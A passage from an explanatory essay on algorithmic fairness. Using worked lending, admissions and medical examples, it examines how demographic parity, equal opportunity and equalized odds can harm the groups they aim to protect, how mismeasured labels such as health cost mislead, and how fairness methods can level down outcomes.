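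Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to group A than it otherwise would, when repayment probabilities vary widely within that group. Suppose a fifth of group A repays with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05. In group B, the successive fifths repay with probabilities 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment needs an 80% chance of repayment, so it lends to 20% of group A and 40% of group B. It then lends to 83% of the group A applicants who would repay, but only 45% of those in group B. Equal opportunity requires those two percentages to match. If group A is 18% of applicants, the most profitable way to comply is to cut lending in group A to about 11% of the group. Demographic parity cannot cause such a cut, because it never lowers the selection rate of the group with fewer loans below its unconstrained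 level.

### An illustration with five bands

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Borrowers gain 75 points when they repay and lose 150 when they default, so Δ = 225ρ − 150, and a loan helps a borrower on average if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when she defaults, so u = 5ρ − 4, and it profits on average if that chance is above 80%. Assumption 1 holds. The fifths of group A repay with probabilities 0.9, 0.75, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the fifths of group B with probabilities 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.30. The table shows group A's outcome curve as the bank lends to each fifth in turn.

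| Share of group A with a loan | Repayment probability of the last fifth added | Expected score change for that fifth | Mean change for all of group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0.75 | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 0.4 | −60 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 0.2 | −105 | −21.75 |

The curve peaks at 40% and crosses zero just below 79%.

Now suppose that group A makes up 18 of every 100 applicants. Without constraints, the bank would lend to 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Under demographic parity, it must lend to the same share of each group. Raising that share from 60% to 80% adds 3.6 people from group A, on whom the bank loses 2 units each, and 16.4 people from group B, on whom it earns half a unit each. The bank loses 7.2 units and gains 8.2, so it raises the share.

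| Policy | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Mean change, group A | Mean change, group B | Bank's profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20% | 80% | +10.5 | +48.75 | 46.9 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −0.75 | +48.75 | 35.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | 68% | +11.25 | +42.3 | 37.4 |

Demographic parity quadruples the number of loans to group A but leaves the group's mean score slightly lower than it was at the start. The bank loses a quarter of its profit, and group B gains nothing. Compared with unconstrained lending, equal opportunity leaves group A a little better off and group B and the bank somewhat worse off.

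Most of these results depend on group A's share of applicants. If group A makes up 30 of every 100 applicants, raising the common selection rate from 60% to 80% costs the bank 12 units in group A and earns it 7 in group B, so the bank stops at 60% and group A's mean rises by 11.25 points. When group A's share is between about 39% and 75%, the common rate is 40%, the best possible rate for group A. Above 75%, the bank lends to only 20% of each group. This is levelling down, because group A gets exactly what it had without the constraint while group B's mean gain falls from 48.75 points to 13.65. In all these cases, selection rates are equal and nobody in group A has become more or less creditworthy.

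The result also depends on how much the bank loses on a default. If group A is again 18% of applicants but the bank loses 10 units on a default instead of 4, the unconstrained bank lends to nobody in group A, because even the group's best fifth falls just short of the new break-even point of 91%. It lends to 60% of group B. Demographic parity makes the bank lend to 40% of each group, and group A's mean change rises from zero to +14.25. The constraint helps group A because the unconstrained bank was far more cautious than the group's borrowers needed it to be.

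The failure at 80% looks like misspecification, since common rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% all satisfy demographic parity, yet the resulting change in group A's mean ranges from +14.25 to −0.75. The bank then chooses among the equal-rate policies by profit.

### Credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the same American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They kept two groups, black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, and set their shares of the population at 18% and 82%. They took the scores and repayment rates from the data, but assumed that a borrower's score would rise by 75 points on repayment and fall by 150 on default.

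When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity did active harm to black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and it changed their mean score by about as much as unconstrained lending did. When the loss was ten times the profit, none of the policies did active harm. Liu and colleagues remark that where profit is badly aligned with borrowers' interests, as at the ratio of ten, constraints may serve the minority group better.

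The simulation shows that the harmful case can arise with ordinary score distributions. This matters because a theorem about what can happen may apply only to unusual populations. But the simulation doesn't measure what demographic parity does to black Americans, since no bank adopted the policy and no one's score changed. The harm also depends on the 75 and 150 points, which are guesses. The repayment data count a borrower as defaulting if she fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. That measures how people handled all their debts, which may differ from how they would handle one new loan.

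### When the bank underrates group A

So far the bank has known each applicant's true chance of repaying, but Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that systematically underestimates group A's scores. They prove that this bank lends less to group A than a bank with accurate scores would, both without a constraint and under demographic parity. The same holds under equal opportunity if the errors also make the bank underestimate the group's true positive rate. Because the criteria usually increase lending to group A, they counteract this underlending and do harm in a narrower range of cases.

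In the illustration, suppose the bank mistakes each fifth of group A for the next one down, so it sees repayment probabilities of 0.75, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and, for the lowest fifth, 0.1. With the original loss ratio of 4 and group A at 18% of applicants, the unconstrained bank refuses everyone in the group. Under demographic parity, it lends to 60% of each group, and group A's true mean change is +11.25. That change would be zero without the constraint, and −0.75 with the constraint and accurate scores.

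Regulators have a stronger case for demographic parity the more reason they have to think that banks misjudge group A. If credit scores understate what group A can repay, a simulation that takes the scores at face value will tend to make the constraints look worse than they are. Liu and colleagues let repayment rates at a given score differ by race in their simulation, and note that mismeasured scores could explain the difference.

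### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single round of lending, so it does not include any later recovery. Liu and colleagues chose one round partly because designers usually have some idea of when they will next review a system, and partly because other economic changes may outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods.

The outcome is a group's mean credit score. When the bank in the illustration lends to 60% of group A, the best two fifths of the group gain points on average and the next fifth loses 15 points on average. The model adds up these changes, so a point gained by someone with excellent credit counts the same as a point lost by someone close to being shut out of borrowing.

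The assumption most favourable to the unconstrained bank is that refusal does not harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application may lower a credit score slightly, though by much less than a default. Suppose each refusal in the illustration lowered the applicant's score by k points. The unconstrained bank refuses 80% of group A, for a mean change of 10.5 − 0.8k, and the bank under demographic parity refuses 20%, for a mean change of −0.75 − 0.2k. Parity is better for group A once k exceeds 18.75. A harm that large is implausible for credit scores, but perhaps not for a family that loses its home or a patient refused treatment. Liu and colleagues show how to include the harm from refusal, and their results still hold if unconstrained selection does no active harm. In the illustration, that condition fails once k exceeds about 13.

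The objection to treating equal rates as a stand-in for welfare is still serious. The findings are qualitatively the same when a penalty replaces the strict constraint. To tell whether a criterion will help group A, a regulator needs to know the shape of that group's outcome curve. With an accurate curve, the regulator could aim at group A's outcomes directly, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

### Inframarginality

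The argument does not depend on delayed effects. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that requiring equal error rates or equal selection rates can harm members of every group at the moment of decision. They attribute this to a statistical problem called inframarginality.

In the five-band illustration, the unconstrained bank holds everyone to the same standard, an 80% chance of repaying. It approves 93% of the people in group B who would repay but only 32% of those in group A. This is because most of group A's repayers are in bands where many others default and the bank cannot tell them apart, while nearly all of group B's repayers are in bands well above the cut-off. These percentages are true positive rates, which average over everyone in a group who would repay. Evidence that the bank favours one group would come from applicants on the margin,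 those it only just approves or only just refuses. The true positive rate depends mostly on people far from the margin, so, as Long observed of false positive rates, it reflects the spread of risk as well as the lender's standard.

A bank that must close such a gap can't hold both groups to the common standard. Under equal opportunity, the bank in the illustration refuses about three-fifths of the band in group B that repays 90% of the time, and lends to the band in group A that repays 60% of the time. Each person refused in group B misses an expected gain of 52.5 points, and each person approved in the 60% band loses 15 points on average. Group A gains slightly overall only because the constraint also leads the bank to lend to its 75% band.

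Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration is a good substitute, because a lender can satisfy it while discriminating. A bank could estimate risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignore her income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in risky areas, much as banks once did through the illegal practice of redlining.

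They generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if that improves the estimate, and then to apply one cut-off to everyone. For instance, women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason. They argue that, with a suitable cut-off, this policy maximises a natural measure of welfare for all groups.

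The illustration supports them if the cut-off is set where borrowers start to benefit. Requiring a two-thirds chance of repayment from everyone would give loans to 40% of group A and 80% of group B, which is the peak of each group's outcome curve. But a bank free to choose will require an 80% chance, where it starts to profit. The argument for a common standard therefore does not justify letting the bank choose it.

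Corbett-Davies and Goel describe several ways a common standard may go wrong. The data may measure the outcome poorly. For example, police arrest black people at higher rates than white people for the same minor drug offences, so a score trained on arrests will overstate the risk of black defendants. The training data may also not represent the people the score will be used on. Finally, decisions may affect people other than the applicant, or change behaviour over time. A diverse student body might benefit all students, and different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They maintain that equal error rates do not solve these problems and can make them worse.

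That last claim is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' result on underestimated scores, where a parity constraint partly offsets the bank's error. The two are compatible if the claim is read as a warning that parity is an unreliable repair, because it makes up for underestimation only when it happens to correct by about the right amount. Estimating risk accurately is the better advice when someone can follow it, but a regulator may be unable to make a bank do so.

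### Policies that everyone would reject

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem that formalises this criticism. They mainly criticise causal criteria, which many researchers had proposed as an improvement on comparing observed rates. Some of these criteria concern what would happen if the decision were different. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires a college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. Other criteria concern what would happen if the applicant's race were different. Counterfactual fairness requires that, among applicants with the same race and test score, changing their race and everything it had influenced would not change the share admitted. Path-specific fairness blocks some of these influences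 and permits others, such as an effect of race on how well prepared a student is.

The theorem uses an idea from economics. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder strictly prefers. In the running example, a college can admit only a fixed share of applicants. Each stakeholder values an applicant at

u(x) = r(x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

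where r(x) is the chance that she graduates if admitted, and λ, which is zero or more, is how much the stakeholder cares about diversity. Someone with λ = 0 wants only graduates. Someone with a large λ would give up many graduates for a more diverse class.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college, giving the target group fewer educational opportunities. For each causal fairness criterion, they computed the best admissions policy that satisfied it. In every case, a different policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more of the target group.

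Under counterfactual fairness and the version of path-specific fairness that Nilforoshan and colleagues tested, the only permissible policy was a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. Each criterion requires an applicant's chance to equal the average chance of the applicants she might have been had her race been different. For the applicant with the highest chance, that average can equal her own chance only if everyone in it has the same chance as she does. If the change of race could have given her any test score, every applicant in the other group must have her chance, and the same reasoning then covers her own group. The result fails if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same fixed amount, but Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are unlikely.

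The general theorem is that, for almost every population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. The same is true of path-specific fairness and conditional principal fairness, given further technical conditions. "Almost every" means roughly that a population drawn at random would be an exception with probability zero. The theorem has two main conditions. First, the stakeholders must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, so they differ only over how to weigh one group against another. Second, the values u(x) must be spread smoothly over the population, with no large clusters of people at exactly the same value. A lender that sorts people into five bands, as in the illustration, does not meet the second condition.

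The theorem holds because there are more requirements than thresholds to adjust. Given the agreement among stakeholders, every undominated policy admits the top applicants in each group, with a separate threshold for each group. With two groups, the college sets two thresholds. The limit on places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates together determine both. Equal rates among applicants who would not graduate are a further requirement, which an undominated policy could meet only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would make those rates unequal again.

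Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the causal wording is not essential here. But the argument does not apply to equal opportunity, which drops the further requirement, or to demographic parity. Each sets only one condition, which a college can meet with two well-chosen thresholds. Counterfactual predictive parity, which requires equal graduation prospects among rejected applicants, is another partial exception. Some policies that satisfy it are undominated, though not in the common case where the target group has the lower graduation rate and each group's chances follow a standard bell-like family of distributions.

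*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a later version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's work, states more broadly that criteria of both kinds typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies. How much this should trouble a supporter of the criteria depends on who counts as a stakeholder. The stakeholders in the theorem are people with views about the whole class, such as admissions officers and trustees. An applicant admitted under the constrained policy but not under the policy that dominates it has good reason to object to the change. So does anyone who thinks equal error rates matter in themselves, since that belief has no place in the theorem.

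The theorem also establishes that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is. Although the lottery was far worse than the alternatives in the simulation, a policy can be dominated by a trivial margin. An institution also might not choose the better policy. Someone who supports a constraint as a check on a self-interested bank is comparing it with what the bank would otherwise do, which may be worse for group A than either the constrained policy or the better one. The better policy will often use different thresholds for different groups, and Liu and colleagues note that such thresholds may face legal challenges in lending.

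Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend putting the value of diversity into the objective instead of imposing a criterion as a constraint. They concede that this requires estimating what each decision would cause and finding out what people want. Causal criteria also need difficult estimates, so the need for estimates is no reason to prefer them. Simple parity rules do have a real advantage when people want different things, because a regulator can enforce them without first getting everyone to agree on λ.

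### Tightening the constraint

In Liu and colleagues' model, a constraint harms group A by giving its members loans they are better off without. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, exclude that possibility by assuming that a favourable decision is always good for the person who gets it. They measure a group's welfare as the share of its members who get one. They still find that a stricter fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off.

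Hu and Chen study a support vector machine, a common classifier that sorts people by drawing a straight boundary through the data. Exact parity constraints are awkward to optimise, so they use a substitute from earlier work, which limits the covariance between a person's group and her distance from the boundary to at most ε. They then tighten the constraint by shrinking ε and track who crosses the boundary and in which direction.

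Tightening the constraint over a small enough range often moves the decision boundary and increases the classifier's loss without changing any decision. The system becomes fairer only by its own measure. Eventually ε reaches a value at which someone's decision changes. If that person loses a favourable decision, her group is worse off, the other group gains nothing, and the institution has a less accurate classifier. Hu and Chen derive the conditions under which this happens, and show that several such changes can leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions than before.

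They tested the method on Adult, a standard dataset drawn from American census records, with women and men as the groups. The constraint made a difference only when ε was below about 0.175. Below that, both groups' welfare went up and down as the constraint tightened, and some stricter settings were Pareto dominated by looser ones. A designer who always prefers the smaller ε will therefore sometimes choose a classifier that is worse for the women, the men and the institution.

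The substitute constraint is partly to blame. Covariance with the boundary stands in for equal rates, which stand in for welfare, and either substitution could be the one that fails. Hu and Chen reply that the pattern does not depend on this formula and appears with many of the substitutes researchers use in training. That makes the finding more relevant to working systems, but weaker evidence against exact parity. Levelling down in the five-band illustration shows that exact parity can also deprive one group of loans without giving the other any more.

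Hu and Chen also describe classifiers in terms of welfare economics. They consider a planner with a fixed supply of some good, such as loans, who attaches a weight to each person's welfare and maximises the weighted total. They show that for any set of decisions a trained classifier makes, there are weights that would lead the planner to make the same ones. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much she would gain from a little more of the good. The weights therefore show whose welfare a planner would have to favour to make the same decisions as a given classifier, whether or not it is subject to a fairness constraint. Choosing a fairness criterion changes those weights, usually without anyone having discussed them.

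Hu and Chen call the principle of never choosing a Pareto-dominated option imperfect, and do not conclude that welfare is all that matters. They accept that there are reasons to limit inequality that a sum of utilities does not capture, but object to designers who never give those reasons and who may take favourable decisions away from a disadvantaged group to improve a score on a fairness metric.

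## The case that the fault lies in what is measured

In most of the lending examples so far, the bank knew each applicant's true chance of repaying. Real institutions work from records, such as a court's arrests, a hospital's bills or a lender's late payments. The late payments may partly reflect how patient the lender's clerks were with different customers. If the records misrepresent group A, a fairness criterion calculated from them can mislead before anyone optimises for it. A criterion can also mislead because it assumes a moral view that doesn't suit the decision. In both cases the fault lies in what the designer chose to measure, so a better optimisation method will not fix it.

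### Construct validity

Social scientists distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurements they use to infer it. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a construct that researchers can estimate from income, but an artist with a large inheritance and small earnings will then look poor. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms researchers attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

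Validity differs from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. His teaching can hardly have improved that much, so the model was unreliable. A reliable measurement can still be invalid, as when a tape measure missing its first two centimetres gives the same wrong height every time.

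Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

| Aspect | Question | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measurement cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, since it omits wealth, education and occupation |
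| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measurements? | Partly, since broader indices also include income |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | A perfect correlation with gender would be a bad sign |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things? | Probably, for instance what people buy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support hypotheses about the construct? | Mostly, though wealthy students have low incomes and good health |
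| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A benefits office that miscounts monthly income underpays claimants |

These are matters of degree, and a measurement can do well on some and badly on others. Researchers still use the framework, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to the practice of having language models judge text.

Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. They interpret the COMPAS dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe as a disagreement about values, although it looked like one about statistics. Predictive parity gives a high-risk label the same meaning for black and white defendants, while equal error rates make the two groups' exposure to mistakes comparable. Jacobs and Wallach object that the mathematics hides the choice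 between these criteria from the defendants it affects.

*The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) likewise traces conflicts between criteria to unstated moral and factual assumptions. Using equal opportunity, for example, means assuming that a lender owes a fair chance only to people who would repay. A perfectly accurate lender satisfies this criterion. But if wealthy people find it easier to repay, such a lender may keep refusing people from poor families, who then never get the loan that might have made them wealthier.

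Construct validity cannot settle what fairness is, because testing whether a formula captures fairness requires choosing a definition of it first. If someone defines fairness as equal selection rates, demographic parity captures it exactly. The framework is more conclusive about the outcome Y, because people disagree less about what it means to need medical care, for example, than about what it means to be fair.

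### Health cost as a label for health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to help decide who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind. Its manufacturer wanted to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but the label (the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict) was each patient's total medical cost.

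Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the risk scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

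Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes all reduce the care black patients receive. Because the algorithm predicted their costs accurately, it underestimated their needs.

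Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each algorithm placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
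| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these labels as a measure of who would benefit, but the black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first label to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and Obermeyer's team then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This figure describes how a new score would rank patients in existing data, not whether anyone became healthier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a tool called AEquity to the same case. Its developers report that the tool can find the less biased label from a racially balanced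 sample of only 1,024 patients.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count may also understate need among black patients. The hospital also cares about who would benefit from the programme, and it assumes that the neediest patients would benefit most. Replacing cost with illness improves the measurement of need but does not test this assumption.

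Such an error can last partly because everyone in an industry makes it. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement among tools with the same flaw is falsely reassuring, and they make the same point about risk scores that treat arrests as a record of crime.

The hospital's algorithm had a badly chosen prediction target, and it shows how a fairness criterion can fail to detect a serious problem. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients, of whom 30 need extra care. All 30 in group B run up high bills, but only 18 of the 30 in group A do, because the other 12 cannot get appointments. An algorithm that predicts high bills perfectly selects 30 people in group B and 18 in group A. If an auditor takes high bills as the outcome Y, the algorithm satisfies equal opportunity, equalized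 odds and predictive parity. It still misses 40% of the people in group A who need extra care. The hospital's algorithm is not evidence that fairness constraints backfire, because nobody had imposed one on it.

Demographic parity does detect a problem here, because it ignores Y and compares the selection rates, 30% and 18%. Enforcing it might not help much, though. The algorithm would have to select 12 more people in group A, and it would select those with the next-highest predicted bills, who may not be the 12 who need care.

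### From potential to utility

The moral reasoning that leads from a label to a criterion can be wrong, as can the label itself. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck and colleagues (2020) set out when demographic parity follows from a view about justice. They adopt the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the potential people are born with and the abilities they later develop. Weerts and colleagues extend this framework to support their claim that fairness measures are particularly sensitive to Goodhart's law.

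Hertweck and colleagues describe the same people in four spaces: their innate potential (the potential space), the characteristics they actually have (the construct space), the data about them (the observed space) and the model's predictions (the decision space). Weerts and colleagues add a utility space, which contains the benefit or harm each decision causes the person. Inequality between groups can arise or grow at every step from one space to the next.

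| Step | Distortion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to construct | Life's bias | Poor schools keep talented students from getting good grades |
| Construct to observed | Measurement bias | Managers give women lower appraisals than equally capable men |
| Observed to decision | Technical bias | The symptoms in a model's data reveal a disease in women but not in men |
| Decision to utility | Unequal utility | A job interview is worth more to someone without a job |

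Hertweck and colleagues argue that life's bias is unjust when it comes from circumstances and acceptable when it comes from a person's own choices. Suppose two groups have equal potential and differ in ability only because of unjust circumstances. If people should be treated according to their potential, both groups should get favourable decisions at the same rate, which is demographic parity. The argument works best when everyone wants the favourable decision, as when an employer offers interviews to candidates who could all do the job.

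If measurement bias has made the recorded outcomes wrong, equalized odds is unsuitable, because it compares error rates calculated from those outcomes. Demographic parity does not use recorded outcomes, but a designer who chooses it for this reason has to assume that the groups' true base rates are equal. Equalized odds is a reasonable measure of fairness when the recorded outcomes are accurate, base rates are equal, and the only distortion is technical bias, because a gap in error rates then means that the model serves one group worse than the other.

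### When parity withholds treatment

Weerts and colleagues added the utility space because the case for demographic parity fails when a favourable prediction helps some people and hurts others. Hertweck and colleagues had already noticed such counterexamples.

In the main example, a model predicts who will develop a deadly disease, and doctors give those people a preventive treatment. Its side effects are so severe that it is worth having only for someone who would otherwise fall ill. Everyone has the same innate tendency to develop the disease, but people in group A are at higher risk because more of them live where nutritious food is hard to get, and historical injustice has left them too poor to move. Hertweck and colleagues' argument for parity applies here because unjust life's bias has led people with equal potential to have unequal risks.

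Suppose there are 100 people in group A, of whom 20 would develop the disease, and 900 in group B, of whom 90 would. With a perfect model, the hospital treats exactly those 110 people, 20% of group A and 10% of group B. This violates demographic parity. If the hospital lowers group A's rate to 10% to correct for the injustice that put its members at risk, ten of them who will develop a deadly disease go untreated.

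Parity requires only equal rates, so the hospital could either diagnose fewer people in group A, which Weerts and colleagues say parity would require, or treat 20% of group B, which would expose 90 healthy people to the side effects. The first policy makes ten errors and the second makes 90, so a designer who maximises accuracy under the constraint will choose the first, and people in group A will go without treatment because their group is small.

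Equalized odds permits the perfect model, so it does better in this example. It is not a general solution, because equal error rates need not mean equal benefit. Suppose a false alarm and a missed case are equally harmful. A model might make only false alarms in group A and only missed cases in group B, with the same number of errors per person in each group. Both groups then suffer the same harm per person, although the model violates equalized odds.

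### Thresholds and what they assume

A fairness measure may suit a situation but still work badly as a constraint in it. Weerts and colleagues argue this about Hardt and colleagues' method of setting a separate decision threshold for each group.

Every such threshold implies a view about how bad the possible mistakes are. Let c(FP), c(TN), c(FN) and c(TP) be the costs of a false positive, true negative, false negative and true positive. If the score is a calibrated probability, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

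t* = (c(FP) − c(TN)) / (c(FP) − c(TN) + c(FN) − c(TP))

For the bank in the five-band illustration, this gives a threshold of 4/(4 + 1) = 80%. A threshold of 60% would be best if a default cost only 1.5 times what a repayment earns. A bank that requires 80% from group B and 60% from group A is acting as if defaults in group A mattered less.

There may be good reasons to weigh the groups' mistakes differently. For example, a wrongful refusal may hurt more in a group whose members have few other ways to borrow. But the method sets thresholds to preserve as much accuracy as possible while equalising the chosen rates. The relative weights it implicitly gives the groups' mistakes result from that calculation, not from an estimate of the harms.

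Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two cases of measurement bias in which parity is chosen for the same reason but corrects the error only in the first. In the first case, managers lower the appraisal scores of everyone in group A by roughly the same amount. An employer who lowers group A's threshold by that amount holds everyone to the same true standard. In the second, a disease more often has no symptoms in group A, so doctors underestimate how common it is in that group. Even if equal shares of both groups would benefit from treatment, parity requires doctors to treat more people in group A without evidence of which of them would benefit, so some will suffer side effects from a treatment that doesn't help them.

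### ROC curves and randomised thresholds

Equalized odds needs more than a separate threshold for each group, because each threshold sets both error rates at once. With a lower threshold, the model catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, from the point where the model flags nobody to the point where it flags everybody. A better model's curve rises more steeply at the start, because the model finds most true cases before it raises many false alarms.

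If a model's predictive performance differs between two groups, each group has its own ROC curve, and changing a group's threshold moves it along that curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, so separate thresholds are enough only where the curves cross. The curves may cross at an undesirable point, or only at the two ends, where the model classifies everyone or no one as positive.

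Hardt and colleagues get round this by giving a group two thresholds and choosing at random which one applies to each person. People above both get the favourable decision, people below both do not, and chance decides for those in between. The group's average error rates then fall on the straight line between the two thresholds' points. This lets a designer reach points below the curve, but none above the best that the model's thresholds and their mixtures offer.

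Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. For group B, one threshold gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and a lower threshold gives 90% and 30%. Group A's ROC curve lies entirely below group B's, and the hospital's preferred point on it is 60% and 20%. The hospital can bring group B to the same point by using group B's lower threshold and then turning away a randomly chosen third of the people it flags, which reduces the true positive rate from 90% to 60% and the false positive rate from 30% to 20%.

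| | Cases found | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, before and after | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| Group B, before | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Group B, after | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 |

The model now satisfies equalized odds. In group B, doctors miss 20 more cases and flag 90 more healthy people, while nothing has changed for group A. The hospital could have picked another point on group A's curve, but it could have done that without a constraint. Since the model cannot serve group A any better, the only way to make the groups equal is to serve group B worse, which is known as levelling down.

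The lottery is also troubling because two patients with identical records can get different decisions, and the hospital can't give the one it turns away a medical reason. Hardt and colleagues confine the lottery to scores between the two thresholds because they consider these cases borderline. Weerts and colleagues reply that a badly calibrated score may not show who is borderline, and that nothing limits how far apart the thresholds can be. In the example, even the patient with the highest score in group B faces the lottery.

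Levelling down can help group A when places are scarce. If an employer has ten interviews to give, each one that group B loses can go to someone in group A. Medical diagnosis is different, because missing a case in group B does not help doctors find one in group A.

### Levelling down in practice

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard methods routinely produce avoidable losses of this kind. Most fairness criteria, like demographic parity in the lending illustration, do not specify what the common rate should be, and designers usually let overall accuracy determine it.

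Closing a gap between two groups with the least loss of accuracy tends to move both groups' rates towards the middle. A classifier's predictions are least certain near its threshold, so changing them there loses little accuracy. If a cancer model finds more of the cases among white patients than among black ones, the most accurate way to close the gap is to flag some borderline black patients and stop flagging some borderline white patients. Raising the detection rate for black patients to the white level would lose more accuracy, because it would mean changing more certain predictions. A method that maximises accuracy therefore doesn't do this, even though the extra missed cancers among white patients help nobody.

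Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit. They used its introductory example, the training method of Agarwal and colleagues and the Adult census data, and enforced equal selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the gap narrowed because the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. They found the same pattern with a method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 on German credit data. Some of that toolkit's other examples failed to improve fairness even on their training data.

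The worse-off group gained something in these tests, so they do not show levelling down in the strict sense, where nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any loss to the better-off group that is not needed for the other group's gain. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues (2022), whose work Mittelstadt and colleagues also discuss, found the strict version in computer vision. Across a range of tasks, most fairness methods improved equal opportunity while lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

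Researchers often report only the difference between two groups' rates. A fall in that difference from 20 points to 2 looks like success whether the rates end up near 80% or near 50%, and a reader might not notice that either is possible. Publishing both rates would show where they ended up and take almost no extra work.

Levelling down is not always wrong, although it can leave people with formal equality and no benefit. This happened to black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, when the city closed its public swimming pools after an order to desegregate them, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971. But when Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences decades later while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry, many gay and lesbian residents welcomed the step as temporary pressure to extend the right to them. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers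 could similarly withhold a model until it works acceptably for everyone, but they doubt that this describes current practice, where levelling down is mostly an unnoticed result of the method.

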